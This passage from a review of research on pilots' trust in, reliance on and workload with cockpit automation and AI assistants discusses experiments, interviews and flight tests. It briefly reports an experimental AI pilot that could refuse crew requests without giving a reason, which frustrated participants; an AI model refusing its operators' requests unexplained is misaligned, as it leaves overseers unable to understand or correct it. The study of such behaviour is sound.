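- cadets: 236 × 5 × 4/9 = about 524 expected, and the analysis has 516

The totals are much larger than they should be if the analysis covered only cases where the participant and the AI disagreed, so they are weak evidence of how often either group rejected good advice.

The finding about wrong advice is sounder, but its cause is uncertain. Cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, so they had better reason to trust their own judgment. The difference in how the two groups responded to wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove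 this. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public and earned a small amount of course credit for it.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive tests, while the public made almost no distinction. Calibrated trust should give more weight to a better-tested adviser, but doing so brought no benefit in this experiment because the advice seems to have been wrong about half the time under either label. With only two possible answers, that is no better than a coin toss, so the best policy was to ignore the advice. The cadets came closer to doing that than the public did. We can't tell from this how they would treat an aid that was usually right.

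Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference in either group. People who follow wrong advice from a machine may therefore be willing to take advice in general, not just from automation. The experiment could not test for errors of omission, because participants never had to notice a problem the adviser had failed to mention.

### Does trust predict use?

Ranes and colleagues compared what 17 US Army aviators said about automation with what they did. The aviators, who averaged 2,188 flight hours, completed four trials of about five minutes each on the Army's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They could hand any of its four tasks to conventional automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance on a task fell too low. The automation was about 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two.

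Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in another about the system they had just used. Those who scored higher on the first tended to score higher on the second. But neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted the prompts.

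The type of task did predict what the aviators handed over to automation. Across 68 opportunities for each task, they handed over the fuel tanks 59 times and the tracking task 51 times, but communications only 25 times and the gauges 24 times. The first two need continuous adjustment, so automating them saves more work. Workload also predicted whether the aviators accepted a prompt, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. Automation they had chosen themselves tended to stay on longer.

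The aviators used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. Ranes and colleagues suggest that they considered both good enough, although the result looks like poor calibration. The aviators may have been right, since scores rose by about one point for every extra 10% of the time that the automation was on. They also had little time to notice the difference in a five-minute trial. They did not report lower workload when they used the automation more, perhaps because they kept watching it.

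The study is too small to show that trust has no effect on use. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach almost 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one. Participants also risked nothing by handing over a task on a desktop computer. By Lee and See's definition, trust matters when a person is vulnerable to the outcome, so it may matter more in a real aircraft.

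### How trust changes during a flight

In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe flight tests that carried real risk, using a two-seat light aeroplane that the Canadian company Ribbit had fitted with a system able to taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot could sit on board and take over, or a pilot could supervise from the ground. Wang and colleagues call the system autonomous, but they describe control laws and tuned settings and mention no learning from data, so it is closer to conventional automation than to an AI assistant.

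Researchers drew on about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 and treated trust and the trust threshold as quantities that both vary during a flight. The threshold is the level of trust a person needs to let the system continue. The person intervenes when the threshold rises above their trust.

Both quantities changed with the phase of flight:

- **Taxi:** The aircraft moved slowly, so the threshold was low. Test pilots still took over sometimes, because the system accelerated and braked more gently than they liked.
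- **Take-off:** The threshold rose with speed, vibration and the number of things to watch. Pilots kept a hand over the switch that disengaged the system. If the nose dropped suddenly just after lift-off, their trust fell even when the movement was safe.
- **Cruise:** The system held its path more precisely than the test pilots and gave a smoother ride, and trust grew slowly.
- **Landing:** The threshold rose faster than in any other phase and reached its highest level. It dropped back once the aircraft had left the runway.

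Pilots' trust did not always match how well a system performed. In some tests, the aircraft had to rock back and forth at increasing rates so that engineers could measure its stability. The test pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the automated system was, although they knew the system could control the aircraft more precisely.

The idea of a threshold may help explain the Army result. Two pilots who trust a system equally can behave differently if one is landing and the other is taxiing. An impatient pilot may also switch off a system they consider perfectly safe, so a trust score alone would not predict what pilots do in either case.

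The curves in the paper illustrate this idea but don't test it. After the tests, three engineers and two pilots looked at recordings and rated their own trust and thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1, using clues such as when the pilot had disengaged the system. It is circular to infer low trust from a disengagement and then explain the disengagement by low trust. Several of the researchers also work for Ribbit. A stronger study would collect ratings during the flight and check whether they predict what the pilot does next.

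### What questionnaires can and cannot show

Questionnaires are a good way to find out what pilots believe about an aid. They showed that Skitka's students underestimated their aid, which a record of button presses could not have shown. They can also identify a pilot who doesn't know that a function stops working in a certain mode, so that the mistake can be corrected before it matters.

Answers to questions about trust are a poor substitute for observing whether people rely on an aid. The cadets and the public had almost the same average score for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Within the combined sample, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who would follow it. Similarly, *Models of Automation Surprise* reports pilots' answers about trust, which do not show whether they checked the automation more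 often after a surprise.

Skitka found that students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. (She interprets this as showing that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the question was how often the aid was wrong.) However, the students answered after the flights, and those who checked the gauges would have caught more of the aid's mistakes and so given a higher estimate. Their checking may therefore have shaped their beliefs about the aid, rather than the reverse.

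Pilots' accounts of their own behaviour call for even more caution. The pilots who shut down the healthy engine described a stricter standard than the one they had applied, and some remembered evidence that had not been there. They may have been sincere, because people often reconstruct their reasons after a quick decision.

Researchers who want to measure reliance therefore have to record what the aid recommended, whether it was right, and what the pilot looked at and did. A record of when the automation was on is not enough, because it looks the same whether the pilot was monitoring closely or not at all. Ranes and colleagues also tracked eye movements, which could show whether the aviators kept watching the tasks they had handed over, but left those data out of their analysis.

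## How does workload change monitoring and reliance?

The 17 Army aviators who handed tasks to automation did not report lower workload when they used it more. An aid takes over some of the work, but the pilot still has to set it up and check it, and may have little attention left for either. Most evidence on this concerns conventional automation.

### How researchers measure workload

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask pilots to rate it. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), pilots rate a flight from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The raw score is the average of the six ratings. The weighted score counts each rating in proportion to how much the pilot judges that item contributes to workload.

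Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, analysed ratings from 716 simulator missions by 20 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots. Mental demand received an average weight of 0.25 and physical demand only 0.08. The average of three ratings (mental demand, time pressure and frustration) ranked the missions much as all six did, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the three ratings make up half of the full score. Effort and performance ratings varied largely independently of those three, which suggests that the questionnaire measures more than one thing.

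A second way to measure workload is to give the pilot an extra task, such as responding to a light. If the responses get slower, the main task is presumably taking more attention. However, the extra task adds to the workload it is meant to measure, and a busy pilot may ignore it.

The third method is to record physical signs, such as heartbeat, eye movements or brain activity. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load*, a 2017 experiment with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, found that people blinked less when a task was more visually demanding. Blink counts matched the workload ratings for the tracking task but not for the radio task, so counting blinks might not reveal that a pilot is overloaded by radio calls.

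Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026), in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, took eight physiological measures at once from 14 airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots held their altitude while listening to heading instructions. Depending on the difficulty level, they dialed in the latest heading or the one they had heard one, two or three instructions earlier. Brain activity and heart rate best distinguished the difficulty levels, but some measures worked better at low workload and others at high workload.

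The measures can disagree because they respond to different things. A pilot who tries harder may fly just as accurately, so effort rises while performance stays the same. Fear can also raise heart rate. *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) warns that measures which each respond to workload may not agree well, especially for an individual operator. *Real-time neurophysiological and subjective indices of cognitive engagement in high-speed flight* (D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues, 2024) found large differences between people in simulated helicopter flights, although each person's readings were consistent. Matthews (2019) adds that current theory does not explain why ratings and objective measures diverge. The Army result therefore reflects how busy the aviators felt, and a different measure might have shown that the automation did free some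 of their attention.

### Overload and underload

According to Hamann and colleagues, overload begins when tasks require more mental resources than a person has left. Performance then declines because some tasks have to be delayed or left undone.

Pilots can easily stop monitoring the automation because nothing happens if they skip a check while the autopilot is working properly, whereas the aircraft soon drifts off course if they stop steering. If the autopilot then does something wrong, they may miss the first signs. Overloaded people can even fail to hear an alarm, which researchers call inattentional deafness.

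Overload also affects reliance, because pilots need time to check a recommendation against other information. Without that time, they have to accept or reject the advice largely on trust.

Underload also weakens monitoring, because pilots disengage from a task that is too easy even though they have plenty of attention available. This can lead to errors and slow reactions. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display reflects the same problem. An underloaded pilot might rate the workload as very low, so a low rating does not guarantee good monitoring.

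Taking a task away helps an overloaded pilot but leaves an underloaded one with even less to do. Adaptive automation is meant to solve this by taking over tasks when people are busy and handing them back when they are not. In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson combined studies of adaptive automation in industrial work from 2000 to 2025 and found that it reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. It may be harder to use in a cockpit if it depends on measuring the pilot's state, because no combination of sensors yet measures workload precisely, according to Hamann and colleagues.

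### Clumsy automation and the escalation principle

The human factors researcher Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for aids that reduce work when there is little to do and add work when there is a lot. Woods and Sarter explain this with their escalation principle. The crew has more work as problems grow or events speed up, as on the late Asiana descent, and an awkward aid adds to it. One of the complaints they heard from pilots was "Stop interrupting me while I am busy."

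In this invented example, a pilot on approach has 60 seconds of attention available each minute. The aid is the flight management computer, and the autopilot is engaged. Everything goes to plan in the normal minute, but in the abnormal minute a controller assigns a different runway just as a caution light comes on. The figures are the seconds of attention each task needs.

| Task | Normal, no aid | Normal, with aid | Abnormal, no aid | Abnormal, with aid |
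|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the descent | 25 | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| Talking to the controller and the other pilot | 8 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Checking instruments and the caution light | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Making entries in the computer | 0 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Checking what the computer is doing | 0 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| **Total needed** | **45** | **32** | **63** | **77** |
| **Left over from 60** | **15** | **28** | **−3** | **−17** |

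The aid saves 13 seconds of work in the normal minute but adds 14 in the abnormal one. The pilot then has 77 seconds of work to fit into 60 and must leave 17 seconds of it undone. The pilot might skip the 12 seconds of checking the computer and 5 seconds of looking at the other instruments. That would mean relying on the aid without monitoring it, just after entering a new route in a hurry.

Switching the aid off would reduce the work to 63 seconds, still slightly more than the minute available. The time saved helps to explain why a training manager told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn is "when to click it off". An interface with the new route already stored would help more, because the pilot could skip the 17 seconds of entries and the work would just fit into the minute.

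Average workload can hide this problem. Suppose one minute in 100 is abnormal:

99 × 13 seconds saved − 1 × 14 seconds lost = 1,273 seconds saved, or about 21 minutes

A pilot who rated the whole flight would probably say, correctly, that the aid had reduced their workload, even though it had added work during the busiest minute. The example leaves out the second pilot, who could make the entries. Some aids also don't add work at busy moments. TCAS, for instance, needs no entries when another aircraft comes too close, and it saves the crew from working out which way to go.

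### What happens as automation does more

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a meta-analysis that three of them published with Huiyang Li in 2014. It covered 18 experiments and tested the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. They expected a higher degree of automation (DOA) to improve performance and lower workload while the automation worked, but to make performance worse when it failed. The degree is higher when automation covers more of the four stages from gathering information to carrying out an action, or does more of the work within a stage.

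Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside a correction for ties, it compares the conditions two at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is +1 if performance improved significantly with every increase in automation and −1 if it worsened every time. The table gives tau averaged across experiments. The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if automation had no real effect.

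| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance on a second task meanwhile | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 as printed |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |

Automation's benefit in normal operation is well supported. The evidence that it lowers workload is weaker than it looks, because the printed p-value does not match the test statistic beside it. A t of −1.284 from 12 experiments gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.11, so the average reduction could easily be due to chance. Six of the 12 experiments found lower workload with more automation, four found no difference and two found higher workload.

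Performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In the six experiments that included this step, the average tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This may be because people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better and so are better prepared to take over.

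However, only two of those six experiments have a figure for performance after a failure in the table of individual results, and the same three researchers ran both. The −0.90 is therefore a weak basis for a design rule, though it is a good reason to do more experiments. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) offers some support from a simulated weapons task. People responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left them to release the weapon than when the computer did everything.

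Tau also measures only how consistently performance got better or worse. To choose a degree of automation, a designer needs to know how much it helps on a normal flight, how much harm it does when it fails, and how often it fails. A large loss in performance on one flight in a million may be acceptable if the gain on all the others prevents more accidents than the loss causes.

### Does the trade-off apply to experts?

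Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results predict performance in complex work, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested this with professional operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. A computer system with varying degrees of automation guided the operators through tests of the plant's pressure relief system. More automation did not significantly worsen their handling of faults, and their situation awareness improved.

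Wickens and colleagues objected that the failure in the study was a stuck valve in the plant, while the computer system meant to help the operators kept working. It would be no surprise if a better aid helped in that situation. The awareness test also covered which readings were important, although operators in a failure need to know what the readings are. The study had eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real difference, and it did not measure normal performance. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

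In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion. They used three aviation safety events to argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers can define automation failure too narrowly. A strict definition might exclude the Air France 447 accident because the autopilot disconnected as designed, even though the crew had to take over without warning.

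A broad definition is closer to what pilots face. But an experiment can show whether people catch an aid's mistakes only if the aid makes some, so the objection to the nuclear study is sound on this point. Wickens and colleagues accept that their 18 experiments included too few real operators in complex settings, and they consider the question open.

### An AI pilot under two levels of load

In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at Georgia Tech had 27 people identify ships from a simulated aircraft while an "AI pilot" flew it. Only one participant was a licensed pilot, with 130 flight hours, and 22 had never flown. The researchers describe pathfinding and control rules but no learning from data, so the AI pilot was closer to conventional automation than its name suggests.

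Each person flew eight scenarios, which combined two levels of task load with four versions of the AI pilot. The low-load scenarios had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the high-load ones had 20 ships at 15 knots and a more complicated search pattern. Under high load, ratings on a 100-point scale rose by 9.9 points for mental demand, 11.5 for effort and 13.1 for frustration. The share of correct answers to a question about the situation fell from 79% to 61%. Heart rate variability showed no clear relationship with load, the kind of disagreement between measures that Matthews and colleagues describe.

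The version of the AI pilot did not significantly affect mental demand, but it did affect frustration. People were most frustrated by a version that could refuse their requests without giving a reason.

A companion paper, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, compares two of the versions. The simpler one followed a search pattern, and people had to steer it away from enemy ships. The other avoided the ships on its own by choosing the command closest to its planned course that kept it out of range of their weapons. This version greatly reduced damage under high load. But when the danger areas overlapped, sometimes no command satisfied every limit, and the aircraft flew into a danger area without warning. If the person on board did not step in, the aircraft took damage, and the researchers treat these cases as over-reliance.

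Under high load, 19 people (70.3%) answered the awareness question correctly with the simpler version and 12 (44.4%) with the one that avoided ships. They looked at the control station just as much with both versions, so they may have taken in less of what they saw with the second. But the questions also differed, and those for the second version may have been harder. For example, one question for the simpler version asked how many red ships had appeared, while one for the other version asked which quarter of the area had the fewest ships. Differences in the questions could also explain the overall fall from 79% to 61%.

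### Wrong advice on hard decisions

Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, studied reliance on an AI aid trained on data. Their 34 participants had six seconds to identify the object in a blurred image, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right 80% of the time. The study did not recruit pilots or use an aviation task.

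The researchers measured workload during the first decision with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As a task gets harder, slow theta waves tend to strengthen at the front of the head and alpha waves tend to weaken further back, so they calculated:

workload index = theta power at the front ÷ alpha power further back

They then had a computer sort each person's decisions into low and high workload. For the images they had classed in advance as easy or hard, the computer's sorting matched theirs 79% of the time.

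To measure over-reliance, the researchers looked at cases where the AI was wrong:

self-reliance = wrong advice correctly rejected ÷ (wrong advice correctly rejected + wrong advice followed)

The odds of rejecting wrong advice were about a tenth as high on high-workload decisions as on low-workload ones. For example, someone who rejected 80% of wrong advice under low workload would reject about 29% under high workload. People were no better at accepting correct advice under high workload, so they had not simply decided to trust the AI more. People with the AI's help did better than either could alone on low-workload decisions, but worse than the AI alone on high-workload ones. Heat maps highlighting the part of the image the AI had used made no significant difference.

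The scoring method probably exaggerates the effect. When a participant's first answer was wrong, switching to a different wrong answer from the AI counted as over-reliance, but the case was left out if they kept their own answer. Harder images produce more wrong first answers, and so more cases that can only lower the self-reliance score.

The experiment also cannot separate workload from difficulty. The images that made people work hardest were also the ones they could see least clearly, so they had less reason to trust their own answers. A busy pilot may instead have clear evidence on the instruments but no time to look at it. Testing the effect of workload alone would require giving people the same decision with different amounts of other work.

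Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, report from interviews that professional pilots worried less about understanding how a cockpit AI works than about it failing to cope with a complex situation and becoming a burden when they were already busy. The pilots said they would not trust it blindly, but they also rejected checking every recommendation.

Zhang and Reicherts also describe an experiment on diversions, in which pilots had to choose another airport to land at. One version of the aid recommended an airport. Another kept an up-to-date table of the surrounding airports and highlighted possible problems at each, leaving the choice to the pilot. Pilots were less prone to rely on the second version uncritically, and they took about as long to decide as with the first. They decided fastest with the table and a recommendation together, because they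 no longer had to review the recommendation at length.

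## What do AI assistants change, and which have flown?

Georgia Tech's "AI pilot" followed rules that engineers had written, as an autopilot does. An AI assistant that has learned some of its behaviour is harder for a pilot to predict, but it can offer new kinds of help, such as answering a pilot's questions. Several assistants have flown in civil and combat aircraft, though their developers have published very little about how well pilots worked with them.

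### How a learned agent differs from an autopilot

In the 1989 altitude incident, one written rule switched the autopilot to capture mode, and another determined what happened when the first officer turned the altitude knob.

Many flying agents come instead from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. The agent is a function, called a policy, that turns sensor readings into control commands many times a second:

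control commands = policy(sensor readings, weights)

The weights are a large set of numbers that nobody chooses by hand. The agent flies in a simulator, where a scoring rule rewards good results and penalises bad ones, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the average score. Engineers can then freeze the weights so that the agent doesn't keep learning in flight. The finished policy may fly very well, but it contains no explicit rule such as "if the new altitude is below the stored one, keep climbing".

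An AI agent that flies the aircraft affects all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise. The first is that automation acts without an immediate instruction. An autopilot does this at particular moments, such as when it changes to capture mode. The agent does it continuously, because the pilot chooses only the task and the agent makes every turn and dive. Pilots won't be surprised every time, just as a captain isn't surprised whenever the first officer moves the controls, but they have more to predict.

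The second condition is a gap in the pilot's mental model. The manual for the autopilot in the 1989 incident left out the rule that mattered, but its publisher could have added it in a sentence. A learned policy has no equivalent sentence to add. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, warns that engineers may struggle to describe learned behaviour fully through the chain of requirements they use for conventional systems. Testing fills only part of the gap, because the number of possible situations grows so quickly. Suppose a policy has ten inputs, such as speed, height and the distance to another aircraft, and the testers try just ten values of each:

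10 × 10 × … × 10 (ten times) = 10 billion combinations

At 1,000 tests a second, that would take about 116 days. Rushby's program found the unlimited climb after exploring a few hundred states. A real agent probably has more inputs, most of which can take far more than ten values. Testers therefore have to test a sample of the possible combinations, and might report that the agent levelled off correctly in 99.9% of simulated flights. That figure is useful to a regulator, but a pilot would want to know what the flights where it failed had in common.

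The third condition is weak feedback. A learned policy may have no named modes to display, because nothing inside it needs to correspond to "climb" or "capture". Designers could add a second program that labels what the policy seems to be doing, but the label would be an inference and could be wrong. They could also run the policy forward in a fast simulation and draw the path it is likely to fly, which might give a pilot more information than a label would. Losing mode labels may also matter less than it seems, since pilots often miss mode changes on conventional displays.

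Retraining an AI agent can alter any of its policy's weights, so an update may change how the agent behaves in situations the engineers never meant to affect. EASA lists sensitivity to model updates among the ways AI can differ from conventional software. When engineers change a conventional system, they can list the rules they changed, and pilots could quickly learn that TCAS now announces "Level off" instead of "Adjust vertical speed". A pilot who has learned from experience what an AI agent tends to do may still expect the old version's behavior after an update.

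Software can change quickly during development. On the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI agents, updates involved more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 test flights, or nearly 4,800 lines per flight, according to Lockheed Martin as reported by UK Defence Journal. The figure excludes learned weights. Test pilots expect such changes on a research aircraft, but airlines and squadrons would need slower updates, or some training with each new version.

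Designers can reduce all of these problems by setting written limits on a learned agent, such as a minimum height. Pilots can then learn the limits even if they can't predict what the agent will do within them. But limits can conflict, as they did in the Georgia Tech experiment when no command kept the aircraft clear of every danger area.

### What an assistant could do about surprises

The same technology might also prevent surprises. A pilot cannot ask the flight management computer why the aircraft has not started its descent, but an assistant built on a language model (AI that produces text) could explain that the cruising altitude in the computer is 2,000 feet too high.

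An assistant could also watch for mode errors. In the 1989 incident, it might have recognised the controller's instruction to descend to 24,000 feet, compared it with the autopilot's state and warned the crew that nothing would stop the climb. That would require learned speech recognition, because people phrase and pronounce instructions in too many ways for written rules to cover. On Asiana 214, a conventional alert would have been enough, because a simple rule can detect that the autothrottle is in HOLD while the aircraft is low and slowing.

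Like any alarm for rare events, such a monitor might give more false warnings than correct ones.

A language model's answers can also vary, unlike a printed checklist. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, using the handbooks for particular aircraft. The agents omitted steps across repeated runs, and they sometimes followed general aviation knowledge where the handbook required something else. These errors are hard for a pilot to catch, because an instruction that is right for most aircraft sounds plausible and an omitted step leaves nothing on the screen to check.

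### What pilots want from an assistant

Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) interviewed four experienced pilots for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, and the interviews provide some of the evidence that pilots worry about an AI becoming a burden. Three were test pilots who had flown fighters, and the fourth was a former airline pilot. All were open to AI in principle but doubted it could cope when a flight stopped going to plan. One had tried a research prototype that did not plan ahead, and said he would throw a human co-pilot like that off his flight deck.

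The pilots also worried about losing authority. One recalled engineers who wanted to prevent an aircraft from entering a forbidden zone. He objected that the system should only warn the pilot, since the mission might be inside the zone. Trust came up less often, and when it did, the pilots mostly wanted to know why a system had made an unexpected suggestion. One said that a captain can learn what to expect of a young co-pilot by talking to them, and asked how an AI would convey how good it was.

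With a learned system, pilots might lose an easy way to monitor what the aircraft is doing. A pilot checks hydraulic pressure by glancing at the gauge to see that the needle is in the green range, without working out whether 270 bar is correct. This is easy because somebody has marked the normal range in advance. It is hard to define such a range for an agent whose manoeuvres differ every time.

Four interviews can show what some pilots worry about, but not how common each worry is. The same pilots said they had no difficulty monitoring today's automation, but Zhang and colleagues advise caution about that answer because much research on complacency suggests otherwise.

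A follow-up study focused on diversions to another airport. A Hapag-Lloyd flight from Crete to Hanover shows why pilots might want help with that decision. The landing gear did not retract fully, so the aircraft used more fuel than planned. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed short of the runway.

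In the follow-up, *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues showed eight pilots two mock-ups of a diversion aid. One ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other displayed a table of nearby airports throughout the flight and flagged possible problems, such as an approaching storm, but made no recommendations.

The pilots' answers seem to conflict. Six of the eight said they would double-check the aid, and five would make their own decision before consulting it. But seven said they would use an aid only if they could rely on it. One pilot, asked what they would do if the aid had overlooked an important factor, replied, "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself."

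Zhang and colleagues explain this with the idea of appropriation, adapting a tool to one's own purposes, including ones its designers did not foresee. On this view, pilots in an emergency want to fit the aid into a decision they are already making, not spend time judging whether it is right. It helps if they can see the reasons for its output, adjust its criteria and use it on ordinary flights. One pilot had experienced four or five diversions in 12 years, so an aid that appeared only in emergencies would still be unfamiliar when he needed it.

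This is a sensible objection to studies in which people only accept or reject advice. But pilots still need calibrated trust, because a pilot who uses an aid's table of airports depends on the table being complete. Also, the pilots only watched demonstrations. Five preferred the ranking and two preferred the hints, but four saw no great difference in what the two could do.

### Testing the diversion aid

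Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, then built a working version and tested it with 32 airline pilots in an A320 simulator. This is the diversion experiment that the previous section described briefly. The aid was conventional automation presented as AI. It gave each airport a score based on a set of criteria such as remaining fuel, crosswind and runway condition:

airport's score = sum over all criteria of (weight × subscore)

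An airport lost more points for missing a requirement than it gained for exceeding it. The researchers set the weights by hand, but there were so many criteria that pilots could hardly tell why one airport scored higher than another, so the aid was about as opaque as a machine-learned one.

In the most revealing scenario, a power cut had closed Hamburg airport. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without accounting for the fact that most other crews bound for Hamburg would want to divert to Hanover too. The researchers had told the pilots that the aid used only the information in its table, and they counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. The last column of the table below comes from another scenario, in which an engine failed after take-off from Geneva.

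| Version of the aid | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| Table of airports only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | **6 of 8** | 85 seconds |
| Hints throughout the flight | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Recommendations clearly led some pilots to overlook the traffic, since the difference between six and one is statistically significant even in groups this small (p = 0.02). However, the experiment cannot show that hints are safer than recommendations, because a difference as large as six against four would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The hints also introduced their own bias by marking slightly wet runways in red at Berlin and elsewhere. Several pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

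Pilots who asked about the airline's preferences heard that it would like Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, so the aid was not the only reason to go to Hanover.

Time savings depended on the emergency. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with only the plain table decided about as fast as those with recommendations, because they just checked the nearest airport. In the Hamburg scenario, nobody was in a hurry, and no version made a significant difference to decision time.

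In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the most useful feature was having all the information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen wanted to know what the aid took into account, such as whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. A list of what an aid includes and leaves out might therefore do more to correct a pilot's mental model than an explanation of its algorithm, and it is much easier to write.

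### Assistants in civil-type aircraft

Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tried out an iPad assistant in flight that uses a language model to help pilots find the right guidance when something fails. The university's article *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) compares it to an advanced version of the "find" command in a document. It uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the aircraft's manuals for passages that match the pilot's question, and the language model uses those passages to write an answer.

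This reduces the risk that the model will make something up, but the search might still return the procedure for a similar fault, or the model might misstate the correct one. Displaying the original passage beside the answer would let the pilot check it, but checking would take up some of the time the assistant is meant to save.

The team first used a moving simulator at Stanford to stage failures that would be too dangerous in the air. Twenty-four pilots from the school then flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two custom scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The researchers wanted to measure how it affected the pilots' workload, decisions and diagnosis of confusing failures. One member of the test team said the flights had helped him understand what information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure.

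This kind of study could provide evidence on reliance in a real aircraft, but in January 2026 the team was still analysing the results, and the article contains no figures. The paper will need to give the order of the flights, because pilots who always used the assistant second might do better through practice alone. It should also report how often the assistant was wrong and what the pilots did when it was.

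*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator assistant from the same Stanford laboratory that combines manuals with live flight data and weather. With live data, a busy pilot would not have to explain the problem to the assistant, but faulty sensors could mislead it. On Lion Air 610, an assistant that relied on the captain's instruments might have recommended the same checklist the crew chose.

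European projects have gone further and given an assistant some of the pilot's tasks. In May 2025, four test pilots made four flights near Gorizia, Italy, in a four-seat light aircraft with a digital co-pilot called DARWIN, according to *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). When a pilot acted drowsy, the system raised alerts and took over tasks. When a pilot acted incapacitated, it started an emergency automatic landing. When a passenger's illness was simulated, it suggested a diversion or contacted air traffic control.

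DLR reports on its project page, *DARWIN*, that the flights confirmed that the system can reduce workload and improve situation awareness, but it gives no measurements. Researchers in a related project, JARVIS, recorded where pilots looked during simulated flights with a digital assistant and asked how much they trusted it. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes the method but was written before the results were ready.

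Both projects aim to let one pilot fly an airliner alone, at least for part of a flight. That would remove the second pilot, who now catches some mode confusions and other mistakes. An assistant would have to detect at least as many errors as that pilot does, including errors in using the assistant itself.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how much of the decision they leave to a person. The table follows EASA's definitions, but the examples are not from EASA.

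| Level | What the AI does | Who has authority | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct link to users or decisions | People | Sorting sensor data in the background |
| 1 | Supports a person's search, analysis or decision | The person | The Learjet tablet |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically | The AI, under human oversight | A digital co-pilot that calls air traffic control for a busy pilot |
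| 3 | Carries out operations | The AI, with little or no human intervention at the time | An automatic landing after the pilot collapses |

DARWIN could fit Level 1, 2 or 3 depending on the pilot's health. The active level therefore works like a mode, and a pilot could be wrong about which level is active. A pilot who recovers from a moment of drowsiness needs to know which tasks the system has taken over and whether it will give them back.

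The levels also describe formal authority, which is not the same as practical control. A Level 1 aid leaves the decision to the pilot, but six of the eight pilots in the Hamburg scenario accepted its flawed recommendation. EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

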